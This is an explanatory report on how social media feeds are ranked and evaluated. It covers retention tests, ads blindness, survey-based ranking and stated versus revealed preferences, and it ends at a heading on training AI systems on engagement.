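An A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so total queries depend on sessions per user and queries per session. Queries per session can rise because people are failing to find things, so the researchers recommend judging changes mainly by sessions per user. Suppose a typical user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each. If worse results raise queries per session to 2.25 and lower sessions to 9.8, total queries still rise by about 10%. The company could detect the harm only from the 2% fall in sessions. Bing made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for judging experiments, and *Introduction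 and Motivation*, a later textbook chapter, describes how Bing weighs revenue against such measures.

Kohavi and colleagues don't report how the fault affected visits. But people who had a very bad experience because of another bug had still not fully recovered three months later. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* describes three natural experiments with 10 million people, in which visitors to Yahoo's front page avoided the site after seeing intrusive advertisements there.

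YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos fits this pattern. It lowered watch time at three weeks but had raised it by three months. The 2021 post puts the rise at 0.5% over two and a half months and doesn't mention the early dip. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality filters. The filters against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements, made the most difference. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how much less active they were.

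These two tests are the best support for the companies' argument, because both compared users with a group whose content was ranked differently. Both measured only behaviour, so they show that better content eventually increased use, but not how much more valuable people found it.

### How Google measured learned blindness to ads

Showing more ads on a search page brings more clicks at first, but people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them. Google's researchers call this ads blindness. It is hard to measure because the immediate effect of extra ads is much larger than the effect of learning, and varies with the season and other changes to the page.

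*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a way to separate the two effects. One group sees the extra ads for months. Each day, the researchers also show the extra ads to a new random sample of people who otherwise see the usual number. Both groups see the same kind of page that day, so any difference in how often they click comes from what the first group has learned over those months.

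Suppose the extra ads raise clicks from 10 to 15 per hundred searches, but people gradually become 40% less likely to click:

clicks per hundred searches on day t = 15 × [1 − 0.4 × (1 − e^(−t/60))]

With the extra ads, clicks would be 38% above the old level after two weeks and still 3% above it after 90 days, so even a three-month test would show a gain. Clicks would fall below the old level after about 108 days and eventually settle 10% below it.

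With the daily samples, the company can detect the problem much earlier. On day 14, users in the new sample click 15 times per hundred searches and those in the long-exposed group 13.8 times, a gap of about 8%. If earlier studies have shown that about a fifth of the learning happens in the first two weeks, the company can predict the final gap of 40% without waiting for it.

Google's researchers found that curves of this shape, all with the same learning rate, fitted ten different changes reasonably well. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) conclude in *Focus on the Long-Term* that people became more or less willing to click depending on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked on. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which the researchers say was good for both users and the business.

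The experiments show that more ads don't always bring more money, but they are weaker evidence about feeds. People come to a search page for the results and can learn to ignore the ads, but they may keep watching videos that tempt them to stay up late, however often they regret it.

### How long should a test run?

A launch test of one or two weeks would probably have counted against YouTube's demotion and in favour of removing Facebook's filters. But Kohavi and colleagues found no experiment in which a statistically significant effect became a significant effect in the opposite direction as users got used to the change. Significant effects more often grew. Many apparent trends in the first few days were noise. Even when a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the margin of error that the test will have after three weeks.

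Both findings can be right. A test of a few weeks can't detect a reversal that takes more than a month to appear, and most changes don't sacrifice quality for attention. It would make sense to reserve long tests for the changes that do, such as extra ads, weaker filters or more notifications.

Retention is also hard to measure precisely, even in a long test. Most measures become more precise as a test runs because more people visit and enter it. For sessions per user, Bing found almost no improvement over 31 days. The margin of error is roughly proportional to:

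(standard deviation ÷ average) ÷ √number of users

As the test ran longer, the number of sessions per person varied more relative to the average, which cancelled the benefit of having more users. The company therefore needs more people in the test each day. If the standard deviation equals the average, detecting a 0.5% change in sessions takes about 630,000 people in each group, by the standard calculation. A small service doesn't have that many users, and a large one has to divide its users among many tests.

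Finding the ranking weights that maximise retention is harder still. X's formula covers fifteen actions, so trying just three weights for each would mean testing over 14 million combinations. Companies can instead check their records for the actions people take before they come back, but people who comment a lot may differ from other users in ways the records don't show. Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no agreed method for choosing the weights.

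As a rule of thumb, their workshop participants thought that actions that take effort or show a clear intention, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, were the most valuable for retention. The man who argued about the cycle lane also put effort into his angry replies, and they may have been a good sign for retention, since he opened the app again the next evening.

### Inferring value from when people return

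A user might reopen an app ten minutes later to see who has replied to him, or the following weekend because he enjoyed his friends' photographs. A count of visits treats both the same. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the timing of visits to separate those driven by impulse from those that reflect value to the user. The paper, by researchers at Meta, builds on the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues.

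In their model, each session raises the chance of another visit in two ways. The effect of impulse fades quickly, while the effect of value lasts longer. The rate at which a user visits is a base rate plus this amount for every past session:

added visit rate = a₁b₁e^(−b₁t) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂t)

Here t is the time since the session, a₁ and a₂ are the average numbers of extra visits the session directly causes through impulse and through value, and b₁ and b₂ are the rates at which these two effects fade.

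Suppose a quarrel causes a user to make 0.4 extra visits through impulse alone, and an evening looking at friends' photographs causes 0.4 through value alone. In their simulations, Agarwal and colleagues mostly set impulse to fade at a rate of 4 and value at a rate of 1, which we can treat as rates per day. The quarrel then has the stronger effect for the first 11 hours, but after a day the photographs' effect is five times as strong. Since both sessions cause the same total number of extra visits, we can tell which one the user valued only from the timing of those visits.

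Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under certain assumptions, this method can recover what each user values. In simulations, it found the most valuable items even when they differed from the most tempting ones. When impulse and value conflicted slightly, ranking by engagement gave users about half as much value.

The assumptions are demanding:

- Impulse must fade faster than value. When the two faded at the same speed in the simulations, the estimates of what users valued were very inaccurate. The model also leaves out long-term addiction, so it would probably mistake a lasting habit for value.
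- What the service shows in a session must not depend on when the user visited before. Real feeds learn from each visit.
- One user's visits must not affect another's. On a social network, people often come back because a friend has posted or replied.

The method also needs a lot of data. One simulation used about a million sessions from a single invented user. Someone who opens an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many. The researchers suggest combining data from similar users, but have not tested the method on real people.

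*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) also assumes that value brings people back. In its model, people visit more often when recommendations are good enough and drift away when the recommendations regularly fall short. Because both papers assume this link, neither is independent evidence for it. Agarwal and colleagues warn against simply maximising daily active users, because a company could do this by making each session tempting enough to bring people back on impulse.

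### Why people return to things they don't value

A return visit shows that opening the app seemed better than the alternatives at that moment, but not how much better, or whether the user would prefer a different version of the app. Suppose the woman with family in a war zone can follow her relatives on only one network. She will open it every day whether their posts are at the top of her feed or far below strangers' quarrels. If the company compares those two rankings by retention, her visits will count equally for both, and the result will depend on people who have less reason to stay.

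Friends can keep people on a service in the same way, as with the students who would pay to have everyone leave TikTok but wouldn't leave if others stayed. Habit also brings people back, so a company that optimises for retention could raise it by strengthening the habit as well as by improving the app.

Engagement-based ranking does well on long-term retention. Several platforms told the workshop that users they had kept on mostly chronological feeds for months or years came back substantially less. The ranked feeds may well have been better overall, but users in the 2023 Twitter audit wanted the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed. A company optimising for retention has little reason to fix that if the rest of the feed keeps people coming back.

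### How much of the gap is impatience?

Part of the gap between engagement and what users value exists because companies stop measuring too soon. Longer tests can correct this when people notice that something is bad and so use the service less, as they did with clickbait and intrusive ads. In such cases, the company's long-term interests match those of its users, and judging a change by two weeks of clicks can harm both.

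The known corrections are small. YouTube's and Facebook's early results were off by around half a percent of watch time or posts seen, although users may have cared more about the difference in quality than those figures suggest. By comparison, people in the *Digital Addiction* experiment cut their use of six apps by 16% when they could set their own limits. They were still coming back to the apps, so a longer retention test would not have shown that they wanted to use them less.

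## Can a feed be ranked by what users say they want?

A company can ask users whether they would rather use its app less, which it can't learn by counting return visits. Of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, five were already surveying users about individual posts. Facebook's tests suggest that users rate their feeds slightly more highly when the ranking takes such feedback into account. In the largest experiment outside the platforms, people felt better off with articles that matched their ideals, but they chose those articles less often and enjoyed them less.

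### From a few answers to every post

Nobody would answer a survey about every post, so a company asks about a small random sample of the posts that users see. It then trains a model to predict the answers from what it knows about the post, the user and the user's past engagement. The model can estimate an answer for any post and any user, including the great majority who have never seen the survey. Finally, the company adds the estimate to its ranking formula:

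score = engagement terms + (weight of the survey × probability of a "yes")

In the earlier invented example, the stranger's post about the cycle lane beat the friend's holiday photograph by 0.54 to 0.20. Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance that the man would call the photograph worth his time, and a 40% chance for the cycle lane post. With a survey weight of 1, the cycle lane post still wins, by 0.94 to 0.80. With a weight of 2, the photograph wins by 1.40 to 1.34. The photograph ranks first at any weight above 1.7.

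Surveying a random sample of users has an advantage over relying on likes and "not interested" buttons, because the company decides whom to ask and can also hear from people who scroll without pressing anything, if they are willing to answer. A small share of users often accounts for most of the likes and button presses, and some people report posts strategically to change what others see.

### Weak predictions and sensitive questions

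One platform told the workshop that its models' predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with users' real answers, though some models do better. By a standard approximation, a model with that correlation would pick the post the user rates higher from a random pair about 56% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Its predictions would also stay close to the average. If half of all answers are "yes", most of its predicted chances of a "yes" would fall between 40% and 60%, which is why the survey needed so much weight in the example.

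A weak prediction is more useful when there are many posts to choose from. If predictions and answers follow bell curves, users' actual ratings of the 1% of posts with the highest predictions would average about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean. Some of the error may also come from the answers themselves, since no model can predict what a user will say if she taps at random to dismiss the question.

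Several platforms found that their models worked better for some users or subjects than for others. A model might do well on cats but badly on politics. A company may therefore have to collect extra answers where its model is weak.

The choice of question matters too. "Worth your time" is a low bar, because a user can say yes both to a mildly amusing post and to the best thing she has read all week. A YouTube survey dealt with this by offering mostly positive answers: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

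A company that tries several wordings of a survey question can pick the one that supports what it already wanted to do. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. The question may still have been good, but a company that selects questions this way learns less about what its users want.

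### What platforms have achieved

In a 2020 test, Facebook used predicted answers to the "worth your time" question when ranking political content. Views of misinformation fell by 12%, which is encouraging because the question was not about accuracy. But the test lasted only 15 days and covered only political content, and a fall in misinformation does not show that users were happier with their feeds.

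In Facebook's "good for the world" survey, users rated the 1–2% of posts with the widest reach as bad for the world more often than the average post, and as good for the world less often. As described earlier, though, Facebook weakened its "bad for the world" model after the first version reduced how often people opened the app.

Facebook also had some success with negative feedback. In a 2022 analysis, it reported the effects of a model that predicted dislikes from signals such as the X that users can press in the corner of a post. When the company added this model to its ranking, three survey measures improved:

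- "Worth your time" rose by 3.3%.
- "Helps to understand political issues" rose by 3.9%.
- "Leads to useful political discussions" rose by 4.3%.

Viral inflammatory content also fell by 8–10%. These gains are more convincing because Facebook didn't train the model on the survey questions it used to judge the result. They also suggest that a button can help people who never press it, since the model can predict what they would dislike.

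Other platforms have published less about their results. YouTube researchers explained in 2019 how they train a neural network to predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking. Instagram said in 2021 that it asks people whether a reel (a short video) is entertaining or funny and predicts their answers. Cunningham and colleagues give no figures for how much either system improved satisfaction.

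Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but that other models did not. The result depended on the survey question and on whether the company counted views or sessions. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence about this correlation. Even a published correlation would not show whether better-rated posts bring people back or whether people who come back anyway give higher ratings.

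### Using a rare signal to interpret common ones

A company can learn from the few users who volunteer a clear opinion instead of running a survey. Milli, Belli and Hardt developed a way to do this in 2020 and applied it to Twitter's notifications. They assumed that a user either values a notification or doesn't, and that this can't be observed directly. They then chose one action, pressing the "See less often" button, as an "anchor" and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

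Suppose people press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value. If they press it on 0.4% of the notifications that lead them to retweet something, then they didn't value a fifth of those notifications (0.4 ÷ 2). So if a notification leads to a retweet, there is an 80% chance that the user valued it.

This simple version fails for clicks, because people often click on a notification to find out what it is and only then press the button. If they press it on 3% of the notifications they click, the calculation implies that they didn't value 150% of those notifications, which is impossible. On Twitter's data, the simple version gave impossible results for almost every action.

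The researchers fixed this by accounting for people being more likely to press the button after opening a notification. If people press it on 8% of the unwanted notifications they click, then 37.5% of clicked notifications are unwanted (3 ÷ 8), and a clicked notification has a 62.5% chance of being valued. To estimate the real figures, they compared notifications Twitter sent at random with those its algorithm chose. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones.

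The researchers fitted the model to three days of data on millions of users. It estimated a 65% chance that a user valued a notification they clicked, 77% if they watched a video, 84% if they followed a link and 93% if they replied. The estimates also depended on how actions were combined. If a user opened a notification from their phone's home screen and then spent a long time on Twitter, the chance of value was 91%. If they clicked on it while already using the app, the chance was 64%, because they might have stayed anyway. A ranking formula that adds up weighted actions can't account for this difference.

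Milli, Belli and Hardt checked that the results were plausible, for example that a reply counted for more than a click. They suggest comparing the results with survey answers but did not do so. That comparison matters because replies can be angry. The man who argued about the cycle lane never pressed a button to see less, so this method could treat his angry replies as strong evidence that he valued the post. Using a positive anchor such as a like would have its own problems, since people sometimes like a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation.

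### Recommending what people would ideally read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues tested whether people benefit from recommendations that match their ideal preferences. They first showed 898 people 52 posts of news articles and asked how much they "actually" wanted to read each one and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used the answers to train models of both preferences.

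In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants said how likely they were to read or save each of 42 articles. Each participant then received one recommendation from a set of ten other articles. Some received the article the models predicted they would actually most want to read, some received the one the models predicted they would ideally most want to read, and the rest received a random article. Both kinds of personalised recommendation beat the random one on every measure.

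The table compares actual and ideal recommendations for the 2,504 people who would have been recommended a different article by each. Participants answered on seven-point scales, except for the choice and the price. Everyone had to read the recommended article, even if they had not chosen it. The differences in SD are estimated from the published test statistics, assuming groups of equal size.

| Measure | Actual preference | Ideal preference | Difference (SD) |
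|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% | n/a |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 | −0.26 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 | +0.37 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 | +0.20 |
| Felt the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 | +0.32 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 | +0.09 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 | +0.10 |

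The recommendations tailored to ideal preferences were more likely to include personal finance tips and less likely to include a celebrity paternity scandal. People enjoyed them less but felt better off, as the two-selves model predicts. A company choosing by clicks would have chosen the recommendations tailored to actual preferences.

On a real service, however, people benefit only from the articles they open. If the lowest point on the "better off" scale means no benefit, and people who choose an article benefit as much as the average participant, each ideal recommendation would produce 0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16 points of benefit, and each actual one 0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14. The advantage almost disappears, which supports Anwar and colleagues' argument that a service should recommend the most enriching item the user is likely to choose.

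The experiment probably also overstates how often the choice between actual and ideal preferences matters, because Khambatta and colleagues picked the ten articles partly for the gap between the two. Each participant read only one article and said whether they would use the service again, which is much weaker evidence than coming back. Both preferences were measured with survey questions, so the study did not test a ranking trained on real clicks.

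A similar pattern appears on Instagram, where a system described in *CLEAR* (2026) recommends reels using interests that people have declared in their own words. Among viewers with at least one declared interest, reels linked to those interests had a like rate of 11.55%, compared with 9.90% for other recommended reels. The ratio of positive to negative taps on the content controls was 6.44 for the linked reels and 2.95 for the others. But people spent 10% less time on each linked reel and were more likely to skip it within three seconds. A ranking based only on viewing time would tend to demote these reels, even though people responded to them more favourably. Users were not randomly assigned, so the reels' length or subject could explain some of the difference.

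### Ranking by chosen values

Users can also state preferences about a whole feed. The system in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* gives users of X a slider for each of 19 values, from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more). An AI model scores each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each value. The system multiplies each score by that value's slider setting and adds up the results. If a user sets caring to 1 and wealth to −0.5, a post that scores 6 for caring and 4 for wealth gets a total of 4.

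The researchers tested whether people could tell the new feed from X's own ranking. In an experiment with 141 people, the system ranked posts by a single value that each participant held strongly, and they identified the right feed 76% of the time. In a second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who changed one slider were right 73% of the time, and those who changed more than one were right 62% of the time, better than the 50% expected from guessing.

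For the 47 people who could change all 19 sliders, the average rank correlation between the new order and X's order was 0.06, which means that any two posts would appear in the same order in both feeds about 53% of the time. This does not establish the researchers' conclusion that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see, because a random order would also be uncorrelated with X's, and X had already selected every post for the participant's For You feed. The experiments show that users can steer a feed by their values, but not that they are happier with the result, because the researchers never asked which feed people preferred.

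### Curating a feed for someone else

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, researchers gave young American adults one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. Participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them more.

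The researchers then interviewed 20 people who had engaged with a kind of low-quality news but gave it one coin or none. This is a loose test of conflicting preferences, because someone who gave a post one coin had hardly rejected it. An even split would give each post 1.25 coins.

The interviewees acted as the algorithm for one of three fictional users: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They selected and ranked posts from a set of 15, then compared their feed with one that ranked the posts by total engagement. They found their own feeds more satisfying and higher in quality. Their rankings resembled the engagement ranking less than random rankings did.

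The curated feeds had about as wide a mix of left-leaning and right-leaning sources as the engagement feed. In the 2023 Twitter audit, by contrast, ranking by users' own answers favoured their political side. People may be more even-handed when they choose news for a stranger than for themselves, which could explain the difference. The preference for the curated feeds is weak evidence, because people tend to like what they have just made and the alternative was not personalised for anyone. The researchers had also left out people who showed no gap between what they said and what they did.

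### Keeping a feed on course

Even if a user describes exactly what she wants, the algorithm may later infer different preferences from her scrolling. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension meant to prevent this on Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Users write down what they want to see more of or avoid. While they watch, the extension sometimes asks whether a video fits one of these preferences, or suggests a new one. It also simulates viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's algorithm, and adds and removes videos directly.

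The researchers tested Compass for ten days with 15 people, asking each to complete up to five half-hour sessions on a computer. Eight used the full system. The other seven could also write preferences, but had to remember to update them and start each adjustment themselves.

On average, 49.3% of the videos in the Compass feeds matched what users had asked to see, compared with 20.3% in the other group. Compass users spent 58.7% of their viewing time on such videos, while the other group spent 21.0%. Compass users also felt significantly more in control of their feeds. They rated their time as better spent, but that difference was not statistically significant, and Compass did not significantly reduce the videos they wanted to avoid.

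The main difference was how much people had to do. Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, mostly by responding to prompts in the feed, while the comparison group made one refinement in total. One person in that group forgot the system existed, which fits the low use of controls on most platforms.

Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive because the groups were small and came from a university. From session to session, the comparison group's feeds improved by about 6 percentage points more than the Compass feeds, although they were still behind at the end. A longer trial might therefore find a smaller gap. It could also test whether people keep answering the prompts once the novelty has worn off.

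## When behaviour and stated preference conflict, which should count?

Most feeds give priority to what people watch, but Compass steers YouTube by what its users have written, even when they keep watching something else. Suppose a user tells her social network, whenever it asks, that she wants less political anger in her feed, yet she reads nearly every angry political post she sees, usually to the end. The company will show her more of these posts if it goes by her behaviour and fewer if it goes by her answers.

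Neither behaviour nor stated preference should always take priority. A deliberate choice that takes effect, such as a limit the user sets and keeps, is a better guide to what they want than behaviour like reading something for ten seconds or a stated preference given in two seconds.

### The case for behaviour

People who would count what the teacher reads over what she says she values give three reasons. She has to give up time to read something, but not to say in a survey that she values it. People also flatter themselves in surveys. Finally, they argue that a company that overrides her choices is treating her like a child.

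Behaviour is better evidence of what people want when they have to give something up for it. Someone who pays for a newspaper every month probably wants it, but people give up very little to read one more post. In *Digital Addiction*, people gave up more than a third of their usual time on six apps for $2.50 an hour. At that rate, the ten seconds the teacher spends on an angry post are worth about 0.7 cents, so her reading is hardly better evidence than a tap on a survey. Choices that require giving up more sometimes support what people say. For example, many participants in that experiment were willing to give up money to keep their time limits.

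People give flattering answers about themselves. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that users often answer quite differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. Researchers have long asked about other people to get around this kind of bias. The bias may be worse when others can see the answer. *How to train your algorithm* (Leech, 2026) describes a test on Threads, Meta's text-based network, in which users ask for more of a subject by writing a post that begins "Dear algo". Anyone can read the request if the user's profile is public.

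The bias affects a ranking only if it is stronger for some posts than for others. If everyone rated every post one point too high, the order would stay the same. The teacher's answers may well be biased unevenly, since it is respectable to say you dislike political anger. But wanting to look good doesn't explain everything people say in surveys. Twitter users in the 2023 audit favoured tweets from their own political side, although someone trying to look good might have asked for more balance.

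The charge of paternalism assumes that the teacher has choices of her own before the company arranges her feed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler dispute this using the example of a cafeteria, as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) explain in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent, and the cafeteria's director has to put something at the front. She can't give them what they would have chosen on their own, because their choices depend on how she arranges the counter. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that paternalism is unavoidable and that she should arrange the food to make her customers best off.

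Someone also has to decide what comes first in a feed, but the company can do this without the paternalism that Sunstein and Thaler defend. If it shows the teacher fewer angry posts because she asked for fewer, it is following her instructions. It would be paternalistic if she had asked for more and the company showed her calmer posts because it decided they would be better for her.

### The case for reflection

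People who would go by the teacher's answers argue that she can judge angry posts better when she isn't in the middle of reading one. They also assume that she has a settled preference that doesn't change with her mood, and that she can discover it by reflecting.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, discuss a person who picks one option in advance and another when the moment comes. Some people would trust the advance choice because it is free of lapses of self-control, while others would trust the later one because they think a reward can be properly appreciated only in the moment. They conclude that choices alone can't settle the dispute.

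Choices made in advance can also depend on passing moods. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than after lunch. The teacher's answer might similarly depend on whether she takes the survey after a quarrel or on a quiet morning.

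People also don't always have a settled preference to uncover. In another experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who had been given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked to sell it back, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The gap seems irrational, but the experiment doesn't show which valuation is the mistake.

### What defaults reveal

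A default is the setting people get if they do nothing. People seldom change defaults they say they dislike, so defaults are a hard test both for those who favour behaviour and for those who favour stated preference.

YouGov's 2026 poll *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* found that 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. The heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds, by 44% to 38%. Yet earlier research by Milli, Belli and Hardt, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that only 1% to 10% of Twitter's users opted out of its algorithmic feed.

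People who want a chronological feed will switch to one only if they know about the setting and think it is worth the effort. Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of their users used any ranking control other than following accounts. Some had tried prompting people or showing the control on every post, and one found that this could raise use as much as tenfold. If making a control easier to find can have that much effect, low use is weak evidence that people are content with the default. According to internal Meta documents from 2022, quoted in a court case, young users rarely changed their settings and found trying to change notification settings "overwhelming".

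Platforms may be ignoring what nearly half of Americans say they want, but many of those people may not care much about it. An earlier poll, YouGov's *Social Media Preferences*, asked people to rate each way of ordering posts separately. In that poll, 76% called chronological order a very or somewhat good idea and 48% said the same of algorithmic order, so at least 24% approved of both. The 2026 poll also covered Americans in general, while the opt-out figure is for Twitter's users, though 38% of the heaviest users is still far more than 10%.

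The reason heavy users lean towards the algorithm is also unclear. They may use social media more because they like algorithmic feeds, or they may come to like those feeds through heavy use. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that they adapt to the algorithm and learn to appreciate it. It also reports that the preference for chronological order is strongly linked to age, so an age difference between heavy and light users could explain part of the gap.

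Meta has tried hiding like counts both as an opt-in setting and as the default. According to a 2021 internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite from the same court case, 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to opt in, and 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Someone who saw only one of these figures would conclude either that almost nobody wants like counts hidden or that about a third of users do.

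The two figures tell us more when we combine them. If the two groups of users were similar, they divide roughly as follows:

- About 65% wanted to see like counts enough to switch them back on.
- About 0.7% wanted to hide them enough to change the setting.
- The other 34% kept whatever they were given.

The share of users who would prefer hidden counts is therefore probably somewhere between 0.7% and 35%. These figures can't narrow the range, because the people in the last group did nothing under either default. A survey might narrow it, although someone who has never thought about like counts may have no preference to report. The 65% also show that people who care about a default and can easily change it aren't stuck with it.

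The Twitter figure covers only one default, so it can't separate users who like the algorithmic feed from users who keep whatever they are given. A law that Australia's parliament passed in November 2026 should produce better evidence. Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) reports that platforms will have to ask new and existing users whether they want a following-only feed or an algorithmic one as their default. Unlike poll answers, these choices will determine which feed users get. But the wording of the question could sway users with no strong preference, and platforms will still need a setting for those who ignore it.

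### Is there a true preference underneath?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to be moved by that desire. On this view, the answer depends on how the teacher feels about being drawn to angry posts. If she wishes they had less pull on her, she is like the unwilling addict. If she is happy to be someone who follows every political row, her reading reflects what she stands for, whatever she said in the survey. To find out, the company would have to ask whether she wishes she were less drawn to these posts, rather than whether she wants to see more of them.

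Frankfurt was writing about free will and what makes someone a person, not about welfare. A common objection to his view is that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. The teacher may wish she were less drawn to political anger because a friend disapproves of it, and it isn't obvious why that wish should outrank her interest in politics.

Informed-preference theories are instead based on what the teacher would want under better conditions, which for Sunstein and Thaler are full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This approach works well when someone has plainly made a mistake. Infante and colleagues accept, for example, that people make a mistake when complicated tariffs lead them to pay more than they need to for the same energy. The teacher makes a similar mistake if a misleading headline leads her to open a post about a school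 closure that turns out to be in another country.

It is harder to apply when the post is exactly what it seems, such as an accurate but furious account of cuts to local schools that informs her and spoils her evening. Infante and colleagues argue that even perfect reasoning might not settle which matters more. They imagine Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect knowledge, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But there may be no correct way to weigh health against enjoyment, and if his own values don't settle it either, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is more prominent.

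Removing all of Joe's errors would then reveal no hidden preference between cake and fruit. Likewise, a perfectly rational teacher might read whichever posts come first, angry or calm. Infante and colleagues say that economists who try to reconstruct people's error-free preferences assume an "inner rational agent" whose psychology they never explain. Much the same could be said of the forward-looking self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, which takes that self's values as given.

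Some philosophers defend reconstructing preferences. *The econ within or the econ above* argues that reconstruction doesn't require an inner agent if we judge people by structural rationality (roughly, whether their attitudes fit together) rather than by how well they reason. But the teacher may be able to make her attitudes fit together by giving up either her wish for a calmer feed or her interest in the rows. The argument by Infante and colleagues has limits too, because it shows only that a settled preference may not exist. If the teacher gives the same answer for months and keeps a filter on political posts, she very probably has one.

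Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices should guide judgements of welfare because they are choices, whether or not they reveal hidden preferences. In their framework, option A is better for a person than option B if the person never chooses B when both are available. Features of the situation, such as timing or a default setting, are "ancillary conditions", which can affect what people choose but don't count towards how good the options are.

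Suppose the teacher can choose between a calm feed, an angry feed and a feed of spam. The table shows what she picks from each pair.

| Options | While scrolling at night | In the settings on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Calm or angry | Angry | Calm |
| Calm or spam | Calm | Calm |
| Angry or spam | Angry | Angry |

The calm and angry feeds are both better for her than spam, because she never chooses spam. Neither is better than the other, because her choice between them depends on when she makes it. Bernheim and Rangel would accept that ambiguity. By the same reasoning, it would be unclear whether hidden like counts are better or worse for the 34% of Meta's users who keep whichever setting they are given.

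We could get a definite answer by ignoring one of the conflicting choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow this in principle, for example when a situation confuses or manipulates people. If the app had disguised angry posts as messages from the teacher's school, we could ignore what she chose at night, and the calm feed would be better for her. But if she knew what she was reading, we would need a reason to ignore those choices beyond the fact that she made them at night.

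Behaviour and stated preference may also only appear to conflict. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as relevant to welfare, not as an ancillary condition, so it is consistent to want a meal when hungry and not when full. Similarly, if the teacher wants angry posts in the week of a vote on school funding and calm ones the rest of the year, her choices are consistent, and a good feed would change accordingly.

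In this framework, a survey answer that changes nothing is at most a clue to what the teacher would choose. It becomes a choice when the company acts on it and she knows it will. The company could ask her which feed she wants, give it to her, and make it easy to switch back. If she keeps the calm feed for months, that should count for more than her habit of reading any angry post that still appears. If she switches back on a Sunday morning and stays, the calm feed was probably an ideal she didn't want to live by. If she switches back only at midnight and regrets it the next day, she may want help sticking to her choice. Since some people keep whatever they are given, the company should also try each feed as the default before concluding much from how many users stay.

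### What a user wants, what is good for them and what is good for others

Suppose the teacher decides, after thinking it over, to keep reading the angry posts because she is campaigning against cuts to local schools. Reading them disrupts her sleep for weeks, but it also helps her pupils, because the campaign saves their school library. The feed gave her what she wanted on reflection.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose work Infante and colleagues discuss, argues that satisfying people's preferences isn't the same as making them better off, even when the preferences are informed and rational. Arguments about feeds often treat the two as the same. One reason for the distinction is that people sometimes knowingly act against their own interests. Preferences are still usually a good guide to well-being, because people tend to base their choices on reasonable beliefs about what would be good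 for them.

What a user wants can also be bad for other people. Someone may enjoy posts that mock the other party, feel no worse for reading them, and endorse that taste after careful thought. The harm, if there is any, falls on the people the posts mock and on public debate. No amount of data about that user's satisfaction would reveal it. Asking users in a survey whether a post was worth their time wouldn't reveal it either, but asking whether the post is good for the world might.

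A company also needs a different justification in each case. If it shows the teacher fewer angry posts because she asked for fewer, it only has to show that it understood her. If it does so because she is losing sleep, it has to defend making that decision for her. If it does so because anger is bad for the town, it is no longer acting on her behalf. Infante and colleagues note that governments nudge people to stop littering or pay their taxes on time, although those people aren't making mistakes about their own interests. Debate over such nudges has focused on transparency and democratic accountability. A company that demotes angry posts for the public good should face the same questions, even if most of its users like the result.

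## What happens when an AI system is trained on thumbs-up or continued use?

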